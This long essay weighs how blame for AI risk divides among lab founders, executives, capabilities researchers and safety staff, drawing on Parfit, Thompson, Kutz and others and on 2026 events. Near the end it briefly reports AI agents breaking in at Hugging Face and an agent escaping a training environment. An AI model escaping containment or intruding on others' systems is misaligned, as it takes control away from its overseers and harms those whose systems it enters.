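Labs pay a large part of their salaries in shares, which usually vest, or become the employee's property, over about four years. People who leave early lose whatever has not vested. Suppose an engineer joins with shares worth $4 million that vest evenly over four years, and the price then triples. After one year, the engineer owns $3 million of shares and would give up $9 million by leaving. Employees therefore risk more money by objecting to what the lab is doing as its shares rise in value. Often nothing vests in the first year. Aschenbrenner lost his job at OpenAI in 2024 shortly before his first shares were due, and has put their value at close to $1 million. By his account, he would have kept the job if he had not sent the board a memo about poor security. OpenAI has denied that it dismissed him for raising his concerns.

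Anthropic's listing will let many employees sell their vested shares, and some may then feel free to leave or speak out. But until they sell, they own part of a company that would probably be worth less if it slowed down.

A promise not to criticise a former employer does a different kind of damage by silencing people who have already given up the job and who know things that outsiders do not. OpenAI's version was harsh because it put at risk shares that people had already earned. Anthropic also used to have some departing staff sign such agreements, as Carlsmith complained. Those clauses are mostly gone, but people still fear losing their job or their access, and OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak and colleagues will have made that fear worse.

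Fatalism may be the hardest of these to remove, because it is often correct for one person acting alone. If 500 people at a lab would each refuse to train the next model provided the other 499 did too, but each expects to be alone, nobody refuses. OpenAI's staff overcame this in 2023 with a letter that showed each of them how many others had signed. Employees who wanted a slowdown could similarly sign a pledge that takes effect only if, say, half of their colleagues sign.

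Staff who threatened to quit because they want AI to slow down would be in a weaker position than OpenAI's staff in 2023, who could expect to do the same work for the same boss at Microsoft. They would have to either give up the work or continue it at a rival, which would speed that rival up. About 9% of OpenAI's staff signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and it would take a much larger share to worry the company.

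### What it takes to change a decision

One employee can change a decision that nobody senior cares much about, or one that the company would be ashamed to defend in public, as with OpenAI's exit papers. A senior employee can do more when the leaders are already inclined to agree, as Holden Karnofsky did when he spent a year persuading Anthropic to rewrite its safety policy. There is no good example of one employee stopping a lab from training a model that its leaders wanted.

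A large majority of the staff can overturn almost any decision, but it helps if their demand is simple. A board can reinstate a chief executive in an afternoon, and everyone can see whether it has. A demand to go more slowly is much harder to enforce, because managers can agree to it and then argue for months about what it means. Staff who want more caution would do better to demand a single step, such as refusing to start a particular training run until outside evaluators have examined the previous model. They would also need to keep the support of colleagues whose shares might fall in value, a problem that staff seeking the chief executive's return in 2023 did not face.

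Founders have the most influence before the lab has investors, staff or debts. After that, their influence depends on whether they kept voting control. Any four of Anthropic's seven controlling founders can decide how to cast most of the general shareholder vote, and together they can turn down profitable products, which no group of engineers could do. Sutskever was a cofounder of OpenAI, its chief scientist and one of its six directors when he voted to dismiss Altman, but the staff got the dismissal reversed within five days.

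## How blame divides among those who start a lab and those who staff it

Most of the employees who signed the letter that brought Sam Altman back to OpenAI could truthfully say that their own signature made no difference. Most of a lab's staff could say the same about their work. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether this excuses anyone, using cases of gunmen, trapped miners and weapons chemists. Nearly all their theories are about wrongs that several people bring about together, so they apply to AI labs only if it is wrong to build something that might kill everyone.

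### Risking everyone's life without asking

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2025) compares Altman, who was about to decide whether to release GPT-5, with a taxi driver who offers to jump the gap in an opening bridge with a family in the car. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, and any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström concludes that Altman had an even stronger duty to hold back, although a useful product for millions of people is worth far more than five minutes. Eight billion lives were at stake instead of four, nobody could estimate the probability reliably, and the driver, unlike Altman, asked the people he would put at risk.

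Since nobody can reduce every risk to zero, Häggström also considers how much risk would be acceptable. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He takes that figure seriously but does not treat it as decisive, because philosophers still disagree about how to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept a 2% risk of extinction, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström doesn't name his own limit but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He adds that labs keep releasing models. If each release carried a 2% risk, humanity would have slightly less than an even chance of surviving 35 of them.

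Consent is harder to obtain for a technology than for a taxi ride or an operation. If everyone had a veto, no large project would go ahead, but without one, some people will face a risk they never accepted. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. He thought no such election had taken place by 2025.

The duty to get this consent falls on the people who decide whether to train or release a model, because only they can delay the decision until the public answers. In a lab, these are the chief executive, the directors and whoever controls their votes. An engineer cannot consult the public on the company's behalf or make the company obey a refusal. A mechanic who tunes the taxi is in a similar position, but it is wrong for the mechanic to help knowing that the driver means to jump the bridge without asking.

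Häggström's double-digit figure is for the risk from AI as a whole, and a single release by one lab adds much less, particularly if a rival is about to release something similar. He replies that "someone else will" may explain what a lab does but cannot excuse it, since everyone in the race can say it and the result is a disaster for all of them. The argument from consent requires only a risk larger than people would knowingly accept, so it doesn't depend on his figure. OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the date on his paper, and no catastrophe followed, but a good outcome doesn't change whether a lab risked people's lives without their consent.

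### The problem of many hands

If Häggström is right, the people in charge of the race are doing something wrong, and thousands of others are helping them. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, a 1980 article about governments. People tend to blame whoever is at the top, or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thought both responses distorted the idea of responsibility. If only the organisation is responsible, he explained in *Designing Responsibility* (2017), its members are either all equally to blame or all excused, whatever each of them did.

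Thompson prefers to ask two questions about each person. Did something they did or failed to do help cause the outcome? And could they have acted otherwise, or did they act in ignorance or under compulsion?

He accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. The head of an oil company can be responsible for a crew's mistake without having foreseen that this crew would skip a particular procedure, as long as such mistakes were likely. They are likely when a crew has strong incentives to finish quickly. By this standard, OpenAI's leaders cannot plead ignorance about their agents' break-in at Hugging Face if they knew that a lab in a hurry would probably fail to contain a model sooner or later.

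Compulsion is rarely a complete excuse either. Officials who claim they had no choice usually mean they disliked all their choices, like a sea captain who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The head of a lab who blames the competition is in much the same position. With rivals pressing ahead, stopping may badly damage the lab, but the head still decides how much to spend on safety and which models to hold back.

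Junior staff still bear some blame. According to a review of Thompson's *Restoring Responsibility* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he would judge low-level officials by what an average person could have done in their position. At a lab, an average engineer could probably have reported a dangerous result, but could not have cancelled a training run.

Thompson thinks blaming each individual for their own faults is not enough, because the damage from an oil spill or a financial crisis can be far worse than those faults combined. He therefore also looks at who designed the organisation, and who could have changed the design once its dangers were visible. That puts more responsibility on founders, but they share it with the many people who alter a company over the years, some of whom have since left. He recommends appointing overseers in advance, with a specific duty to find and correct flaws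 in its design. They need to be independent of the organisation and to know it well, which is difficult because people usually learn about an organisation by working in it and making friends there. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is somewhat similar, but although its trustees can choose directors, they cannot redesign the company themselves.

### Why one person's blame does not reduce another's

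In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued against dividing the credit for a good outcome into shares among the people who produce it. Blame may seem to divide in a similar way, so that the more one person bears, the less is left for everybody else. In Parfit's example, a hundred miners are trapped in a flooding shaft, and four people standing on a platform would be heavy enough to raise the lift. Five people are available. If all five stand on it, each might claim a fifth of the credit, or 20 lives. But if one of them could go elsewhere and save ten other people alone, that person should go, because the other four will save the miners anyway.

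Now suppose there are only four people, and one of them could save 50 lives elsewhere. Someone who counted only their share of the rescue, 25 lives, would leave, and the hundred miners would drown. Parfit concluded that people should compare what will happen if they act with what will happen if they don't. By that measure, each of the four saves a hundred lives, although together they save only a hundred.

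This comparison alone does not show who acts wrongly. In another of Parfit's cases, X and Y shoot someone at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed the victim. Neither X nor Y makes a difference, since the victim would have died anyway, but both obviously act wrongly. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone.

One person's blame for a harm does not shrink because others share it. If two gunmen murder someone, each has committed a whole murder, and the same would be true if there were ten. Likewise, a founder does not become less guilty by hiring another thousand people, and an engineer is no less guilty because the founder is guilty too. Compensation does have to be divided, because someone who has lost a million dollars should not collect it ten times. Shapley values, which divide a fixed total, may be useful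 for that.

It is less clear who belongs to the set. For Parfit, the people who together cause a harm are the smallest group that could have prevented it by all acting differently. If the group didn't have to be the smallest, anyone could be added to it, even someone who had nothing to do with the harm. Suppose a lab has 1,000 engineers and needs at least 600 of them to train its next model. Any 401 could prevent the model by refusing, so there are an enormous number of smallest groups. Parfit saw this problem in a version of the mining case, where five people stand on the platform and four would have been enough, and he acknowledged that his rule needed a further claim. A natural solution is to include everyone who belongs to at least one smallest group. This would include all 1,000 engineers, but not an assistant in the marketing department if the lab could train the model just as well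 without one.

Parfit also rejected the idea that a very small chance of causing a disaster doesn't matter. A nuclear engineer may reasonably ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but not the same chance of killing a million people. Engineers also can't ignore a small risk that they take very often. If each component of a reactor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, and there are 100,000 components in the world, the chance of a catastrophe within ten days is about 63%. A lab employee who adds one in a million to the risk of extinction is in the same position, and several thousand colleagues may each be adding as much.

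### George and the keener chemist

The British philosopher Bernard Williams devised the best-known test of the excuse that someone else would do it. The University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”* reproduces the 1973 case. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health and finds it hard to get a job, so his wife has to work, which is damaging their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological warfare. George says he cannot accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist answers that the work will go on regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to another chemist who is much keener on it.

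Utilitarians, who judge an act by how much good it does, would tell George to take the job because his family would be better off and the weapons would probably arrive later. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) sets out Williams's two objections. The first is that utilitarianism makes people responsible for too much, including what other people do. It would hold George responsible for the weapons the other chemist will make if George refuses, as well as for those he will make himself if he accepts. The second is that utilitarianism is incompatible with integrity, because it requires George to treat his deepest convictions as one more item in a calculation.

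Thompson has a different objection to the excuse that someone else would have done the same thing. In a large organisation this is often true, because staff are easy to replace. But if it excuses one person, it also excuses every possible replacement, and nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had nobody else done something sufficient to produce it. This seems right for a lab. An engineer who helped build a dangerous model helped cause the harm it did, while the runner-up for the job, who took a job elsewhere, did not.

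George has a better excuse than almost anybody at a lab. He needs the money, whereas AI researchers can usually earn a good living elsewhere. His argument also depends on his being less productive than the keener chemist who would take the job instead, and a successful applicant for a capabilities job is more likely to resemble that chemist than to resemble George.

Founders have used a similar argument, as Altman did when he proposed a rival to Google. But George could keep a keener chemist out by taking a job at a laboratory that already existed. Founders who distrust an existing lab build a second one, and the keener researchers carry on working at the first.

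So the excuse can be a good reason to think that a person did little harm, and sometimes a good reason to take the job. It is a much weaker defence for someone who took the job for the salary and thought of the keener chemist afterwards. That person may have done no more harm than George would have, but did not take the job to prevent harm.

### Taking part in a joint project

Parfit and Thompson still connect blame to the harm that people cause, alone or together. Christopher Kutz, a legal philosopher, loosens that connection in his book *Complicity* (2000). Levine explains in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* that most people grow up assuming they are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it and could control it. But a group can do great harm even when none of its members made a difference to that harm or could control it.

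Kutz rejects both assumptions. According to his complicity principle, which Pauer-Studer (2018) quotes in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, people who intentionally take part in a joint wrong are accountable for it "independently of the actual difference I make". Their intention to take part connects each of them to the result. If one friend buys wine and another buys cheese for a picnic together, each can say afterwards that they had a picnic, although neither provided all of it. Likewise, people who pursue a harmful project together can each say "we did it".

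Employees often answer that they never intended the harmful part. Kutz imagines an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them end up in land mines. The engineer may have doubts about the company's aims, but he takes part in those aims by continuing to work with it. In another example, Miriam leans towards pacifism but works in a university laboratory funded by the US Defense Department, researching technology the military will probably use in weapons. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz thinks her work makes sense only as part of the larger project, so she cannot limit her intention to helping the colleagues around her.

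Pauer-Studer thinks Kutz relies too much on psychology, because some people deceive themselves so well that they feel no tension between what they do and how they describe it. She would ask whether a person's description of their job is coherent given the organisation's rules and aims. An employee who rejects what defines a company's business cannot coherently claim to be just doing the job well, in the same way that someone who rejects the rules of basketball is no longer a basketball player.

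Both approaches raise a problem for safety researchers. Suppose one says, "I only try to slow the lab down." That is a coherent description of the job if the safety team can delay a release and sometimes does. But if the team has never delayed anything and managers use its reports mainly to reassure customers, the researcher is helping the lab sell its models. A sincere researcher could easily be wrong about which kind of lab they work in.

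Gardner (2007) argues in *Complicity and Causality* that accomplices must contribute causally to a wrong. In his view, principals commit the wrong, and accomplices make a difference to it through what the principals do. Suppose an engineer spends a year on a component that the lab discards before training a dangerous model, and nothing from that work affects the model. Gardner would not call the engineer an accomplice to what the model did, but Kutz apparently would. Gardner's answer seems more plausible here, though the engineer may deserve some blame for being willing to help build the model.

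### Degrees of complicity

Kutz's principle doesn't by itself distinguish a chief scientist from a new recruit. Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin provide a way to do so in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They separate people who commit a wrong together from people who contribute to somebody else's. Those who commit it together are co-principals, and each bears full responsibility, according to Lepora and Goodin's summary of the book (2017). If three founders jointly decide to race, each is therefore fully responsible for the decision.

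For everybody else, Lepora and Goodin say blame depends on how bad the wrong is, whether the person was responsible for contributing, how much they contributed, and how far they shared the wrongdoer's purpose. People are responsible only if they acted voluntarily and knew, or could and should have found out, that they were contributing and that what they were contributing to was wrong. Otherwise, they deserve no blame for complicity.

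The size of a contribution depends partly on how essential it is. Lepora and Goodin list the ways the wrong might happen, weight each by its probability, and find the share in which the person's act is necessary. Suppose a lab has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Half of that chance comes from scenarios that require one engineer's training method, and a fifth comes from scenarios in which a safety researcher's favourable report persuades managers to release the model. The engineer's act is then essential to 50% of the danger and the researcher's to 20%. If the lab would not exist without its founder, the founder's act is essential to all of it. But if the chance of a catastrophe from all labs together is 10%, the founder's act is essential to only a tenth of that, assuming the other labs would be no less dangerous without this one. A founder's defenders tend to talk about the danger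 from AI in general, while critics tend to talk about the danger from the particular lab.

This calculation uses what people could reasonably expect when they acted, not what happened afterwards. A backup assassin who never has to fire still contributes, because the first gun might have jammed. Similarly, we can judge a founder or an engineer without waiting for an AI catastrophe.

Blame also depends on a person's part in the planning. One scientist might help plan a nuclear bomb while another does a technical job to someone else's specification, purely for the pay. Lepora and Goodin call the first a plan-maker and the second a plan-taker, and consider both complicit. Founders who run their labs are plan-makers. Most engineers are plan-takers, but a senior researcher who persuades the lab to automate AI research has helped make the plan.

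Lepora and Goodin think that knowingly contributing to a wrong is enough to make someone an accomplice, even if they don't share the wrongdoer's purpose. Sharing that purpose makes the complicity worse. Hardly anyone at a lab wants a catastrophe, so the relevant purpose is presumably to get ahead even if that puts everyone in danger. An engineer who wants to win the race shares that purpose, unlike a safety researcher who wants the race to stop.

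Even heavy blame is provisional on Lepora and Goodin's account, because they assess how far an act counts against someone before considering what might justify it. A safety researcher may be slightly complicit in a lab's wrongdoing and still be right to take the job, if the research prevents more harm than it adds.

The person who does the worst thing isn't always the most to blame. In one of Lepora and Goodin's examples, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman, and Jim shoots her. Jim's act is worse, but he acts under duress, so Sam deserves more blame. Founders do not threaten their engineers like this. High salaries may tempt engineers, but they are still free to refuse the job.

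### What others did with the lab

Founders often set up a lab for one purpose, and other people later use it for another. Elon Musk helped to start OpenAI as a nonprofit, and after he left it became a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A founder in this position can argue that other people's free choices broke the causal chain between founding the lab and what it later did, just as someone who sells a kitchen knife is not normally responsible for a stabbing. Lepora and Goodin partly agree. They argue that the more choices and chances lie between an act and the eventual wrong, the less certain the act is to lead to it, and the less responsibility the person bears.

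But unlike someone who sells a product to a stranger, a founder chooses the people who will make many of the later choices, gives them money and authority, and tells them what to aim for. When an engineer makes the lab's models more powerful, the founder cannot call that an independent choice, because the founder hired the engineer to do it. Gardner's account supports this reply. On his account, people are responsible for their own acts, but those include contributing to what others do, so everyone has to consider how others will act as a result.

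A case from Parfit counts strongly against the idea that another person's free choice breaks the chain of responsibility. X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save somebody else's life only by doing something that kills the poisoned man at once and without pain, and Y does it. Parfit thinks Y acted rightly and that X is the real murderer, even though Y freely did the killing. A founder who helps start a race may likewise leave later executives with only bad options. If they reasonably decide to keep going because stopping alone would be worse, the founder bears some responsibility for what they do.

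How much responsibility founders keep seems to depend on how the later choice came about. They are most responsible for what they asked people to do, such as building more powerful models. They are also responsible for much of what they should have expected, including pressure from investors and new labs founded by their own staff. They are much less responsible if successors betray them in a way they tried to prevent. Musk can claim that OpenAI betrayed its original mission, but not that nobody could have expected a for-profit company, because he had tried to get control of one himself.

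Different people can also be responsible for different parts of one outcome, which Braham and van Hees call fragmented responsibility. If a lab released a model too early and it caused a disaster, a founder who had left might be responsible for adding another competitor, the chief executive for the early release, and an engineer for a security hole. Braham and van Hees also describe responsibility voids, in which people's actions together produce an outcome that none of them is responsible for. A void seems unlikely at a lab whose leaders have predicted the danger so often.

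### Officers and companies in law

American law sometimes holds the head of a company liable for violations they took no part in. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors had found signs of rodents in an Acme food warehouse in Baltimore. They wrote to Park, but the problem remained when they returned some months later. Park said he had left the matter to subordinates he trusted. The jury convicted him on five counts, and the court fined him $50 for each.

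Under this responsible corporate officer doctrine, prosecutors must show that the officer's position carried the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that the officer failed to do so. They do not have to prove that the officer took part in the violation or intended it. Officers can defend themselves by showing that they were powerless. The doctrine is stricter than Lepora and Goodin's account, because an officer may be guilty without knowing about the violation. But it resembles Thompson's view that people in charge should expect certain kinds of failure and guard against them.

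A similar rule for AI would apply to founders who still run their labs and to employees with enough authority, such as a head of security, but not to a founder who left years before the violation or to an ordinary engineer. The doctrine mainly concerns food, drugs and other matters of public welfare. It applies only where a law makes the violation an offence, so a prosecutor could not use it against someone merely for founding a lab or taking part in a race.

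The most ambitious lawsuit against the labs so far names no individuals. On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models, as Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The four were the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They argue that the companies broke California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, including computer systems.

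The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) uses the founders mainly as evidence. It quotes Altman, Amodei and Musk on the dangers of AI to show that the companies knew about them. It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

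Suing the companies makes sense if the aim is to stop the work. A judge can order a company to stop without deciding which of its people deserve blame, while an order against one founder might achieve little because somebody else could take over. Thompson accepts penalties for organisations but objects to leaving individuals out altogether. He criticised the 9/11 Commission for declining to blame any official, because preventing the next failure requires knowing which mistakes were individual and which came from the organisation's structure. Even if the plaintiffs win, they will have shown what the companies did wrong, but not how much of it was the fault of Altman, Amodei or anyone who worked for them.

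### Four people at one lab

The table applies these criteria to four people at an imaginary lab that is wrongly risking everyone's lives in a race. The first founder has run the lab from the start, and the second left years ago. The two researchers joined recently and have no authority over what the lab releases.

| | Founder who runs the lab | Founder who left | Capabilities researcher | Safety researcher |
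|---|---|---|---|---|
| How essential to the lab's wrongdoing | Essential to the start, and still very influential | Essential to the start, but not now | Usually a little, sometimes a lot | Usually a little, more if the research helps to justify releases |
| Later choices by others | Few | Many, though the founder invited or could foresee some of them | Managers decide how to use the work | Managers decide how to use the work |
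| Part in the plan | Makes it | Made the first version | Carries it out | Carries out part of it, and may try to change it |
| Knowledge of the danger | Extensive | Depends on when they founded the lab and when they left | Extensive | Extensive |
| Shares the aim of getting ahead | Yes | Perhaps once | Often | Usually not |
| Duty to seek the public's consent | Yes | Not any more | No | No |
| Liable under a rule like the one in *Park* | Possibly | Not for later violations | No | No |
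| Likely blame | High | Moderate, or high if they foresaw the race | Low to moderate, or high for a crucial advance | None to low |

The last row is a judgment, and circumstances could change it. A founder who tried hard to curb the lab's recklessness and left because it continued deserves less blame than one who left for a better offer. A capabilities researcher who brings dangerous AI a year closer, knowing the lab is not ready for it, may deserve more blame than either founder.

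The theories agree most about the founder who runs the lab. That person is a principal according to Gardner, a plan-maker according to Lepora and Goodin, and an officer with authority under *Park*. Thompson would hold them responsible for the lab's design. The founder can escape blame only by showing that the lab does no wrong, or that the alternative would have been worse and they actually founded the lab for that reason.

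Philosophers disagree more about a capabilities researcher whom the lab could easily replace. Parfit would find almost no harm in that researcher's act alone, but he could still call it wrong as part of a set of acts that together cause harm. Kutz would hold the researcher accountable for taking part. A strict utilitarian might answer that joining was permissible and that blaming the researcher is useful only if it discourages others. The utilitarian is probably right that the researcher does little harm, but if being replaceable excused every such researcher, a lab could make its whole staff blameless by keeping enough qualified people on a waiting list.

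The theories divide differently over the safety researcher. On Parfit's view, a researcher whose work reduces the danger doesn't belong to the group that does the harm, provided the lab could have built the same model without that work. Kutz might hold the researcher accountable even then, because the work is part of the lab's joint project. Lepora and Goodin would find the researcher a little complicit, though the benefits of the work may outweigh this. Williams might ask whether someone who believes the race is wrong can work in it every day and keep their integrity. A researcher could accept Parfit's answer about the harm and still choose to do the same research elsewhere to keep their integrity.

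## What each knew, and what each owes now

People who contribute to a disaster have an excuse if they had no good way of finding out what they were doing. OpenAI's founders cannot claim that they didn't know AI was dangerous, because Sam Altman had publicly described the danger months before the company existed.

### What OpenAI's founders knew in 2015

In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a blog post from early 2015, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He feared that a system without any goal of harming people might still need the resources they live on, and wipe them out with no more ill will than people feel towards the bacteria they wash off their hands. He thought humanity might have no way to survive this. In a second post, he asked governments to regulate the development of such machines.

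He was much less sure when it would happen, and found it hard to say whether such machines were ten or a hundred years away. He warned that progress might look slow and then suddenly get out of control. But he called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to accept the danger but dismiss it as distant.

Within a week of OpenAI's launch, its founders could also read a serious objection to their plan. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a Slate Star Codex essay reprinted by the Future of Life Institute, imagines a cheap nuclear weapon that usually blows up half the world if its builder makes a mistake. The elites send instructions to every household so that no one country can monopolise it, and within a week nobody is left alive. Altman had told an interviewer that many AIs could restrain the occasional bad actor, just as the decent majority of people together contain the rest. The essay objects that the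 founders were discussing who would "use" a superhuman intelligence as if it were a microwave.

The objection was fair, because Altman's own post had been about an AI that nobody controls. Sharing AI widely may prevent a monopoly, but it does little about a machine that pursues its own goals. The founders had thought about both dangers but designed OpenAI mainly to prevent a monopoly.

The founders did not know how soon powerful AI would arrive, whether their lab would speed it up, or that their nonprofit would turn into one of the world's most valuable companies. Not knowing these things makes a bad forecast easier to forgive, but it does little to justify going ahead, just as not knowing whether a bottle contains poison doesn't justify serving it to guests. The founders' best reply is that they were just as unsure what would happen if they left AI development to Google.

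By 2023 they also knew that they needed other people's agreement. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, they wrote that people around the world should democratically decide the limits of AI systems. They admitted that they did not yet know how to arrange this, and the company kept releasing models in the meantime.

### What a recruit knows in 2026

Someone who joins Anthropic today can disagree with Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, about the risk from AI, but can't say that nobody at the company mentioned it. Hubinger estimates a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade, according to The New Indian Express' *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (2026). He also said that current risks are low and that his estimate assumes a lack of proper safeguards, as Maxwell (2026) reported in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*.

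Recruits learn more once they are inside. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones altogether. Outsiders mostly cannot judge for themselves whether those models are safe to release. So even if an engineer had a decent excuse for joining, their excuse for staying may be much weaker.

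Founders therefore had less information than recruits have now, but they also had more power, which affects expected harm far more. In an earlier invented example, a founder added 0.28 percentage points of risk and an ordinary employee added 0.0002. Suppose the founder saw only a 10% chance that the lab would be dangerous at all, while the employee is 90% sure that it is. By their own estimates, the founder adds 0.028 points and the employee 0.00018, so the founder still does more than 150 times as much expected harm.

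Information matters more for blame. The employee in this example believes the work is dangerous and does it anyway, while the founder sincerely thought the lab would probably be harmless. But the founder should have investigated very thoroughly first, given a 10% chance of creating a danger to everyone. People with more power to do harm have a stronger duty to find out whether they are doing it.

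The founders' uncertainty in 2015 excuses, at most, what they did that year. Altman has known at least as much as his recruits in every year since, and he has kept making decisions with that knowledge. The people who founded labs in 2026 have the least excuse, because they knew as much as a recruit would and had the power of founders.

### Convenient beliefs

William Saunders spent three years on OpenAI's alignment and Superalignment teams. He believes that people who have put a lot of time into building something and making it safe, including safety researchers like himself, cannot be trusted to think critically about how it might go wrong. He doesn't blame greed alone, because it is hard to work on something every day while seriously considering that it should not exist.

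Saunders also defines racing in a way that shows where founders are most likely to deceive themselves. Alice is racing Bob if she does something that would be bad for everyone else and justifies it by saying that it helps her win and that Bob's victory would be worse. Her justification depends on her opinion of Bob, and she is hardly impartial about him. Bengio and Zarkesh have described similar self-deception in themselves.

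Dario Amodei's case rests on another convenient belief. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he recalls the "basic, haunting question" of whether to work in AI at all. He decided that the risk of disaster depended on the builders' choices, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll, and that the right choices could make it very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, observes that Amodei has to believe this because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy.

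Amodei's belief may be true even if it is convenient for him. Mowshowitz agrees that, in practice, safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But if Amodei needs the belief to run the company he founded, his confidence in it is poor evidence for anyone else.

An employee has less at stake in the company's overall strategy, but feels the same pressure in smaller decisions. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 after two years of safety work there, including building defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. In the resignation letter published in *Why I Left Anthropic* (Mrinank, 2026), he told colleagues that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the company, "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", and that people there constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most.

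The letter gives no examples. Sharma had set out his concerns in two internal documents, but confidentiality agreements prevent him from sharing them. His letter shows that a conscientious employee who admired the company felt this pressure, but not which decisions the pressure made worse, if any.

Saunders's remedy is to set rules before a decision comes up, and to choose rules that would limit the damage even if one's own view of the world were wrong. He saw the need for them while OpenAI was drafting its Preparedness Framework, a policy for measuring dangerous abilities. The most severe level, "Critical", covered systems that might help create a weapon capable of killing millions of people. The first draft did not say whether OpenAI would release such a system. A senior executive asked Saunders, in effect, whether he couldn't imagine wanting to release one.

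### Founders who call for a slowdown

On 30 November 2026, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, the heads of several leading labs asked for limits on AI within hours of each other, while all of them were still building it. It remains an open question whether asking for limits is enough to meet their obligations.

Amodei went into the most detail. In September, he had already written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs must slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He now proposed a five-part law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators working inside the labs. It would also limit how fast AI could improve AI and control the overall pace of frontier AI development. VandeHei and Allen report that a lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block training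 or releases.

He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In June, according to Fortune (2026), the company had supported a pause on the condition that several well-resourced labs in several countries stopped too. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American at the time that he did not think the call was genuine (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*).

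In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman propose that labs agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. They would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it, and they also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The two positions are compatible if the limits are real. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs observe it, or what would happen to a lab that exceeded it.

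They favour perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which he published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. He also explained why perplexity would make a poor limit by itself. It is measured after pretraining, so it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, in which the model learns to write code and solve scientific problems. A lab could therefore stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable.

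Zarkesh had complained that Anthropic nearly ignored OpenAI's offer, and Kaplan's reply partly answers him. The reply also follows two of Saunders's principles, to know how close the race really is and to seriously try alternatives to racing. But the two companies have not agreed on any limit.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that big companies can afford but small ones can't. Audits and evaluators do cost a large lab less relative to its size. But a speed limit on the most powerful models would mainly slow the leaders. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed every rule. That would be an odd request if he only wanted protection.

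The founders do owe the public this kind of advocacy. No lab can end the race alone, and in Gan's model a rule binding every lab lowered the risk far more than anything one lab could do. But a founder who calls for laws gives up little until they pass. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. Until that changes, it seems fairer to judge founders by how they use the power they already have.

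Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights better and improve its alignment work, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). It will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait four to six times as long. He could reasonably say that 60 days would put Anthropic too far behind if its rivals didn't wait at all, but the 14 days then show how much ground he is prepared to lose. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a training environment. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) had reported a similar pause in August.

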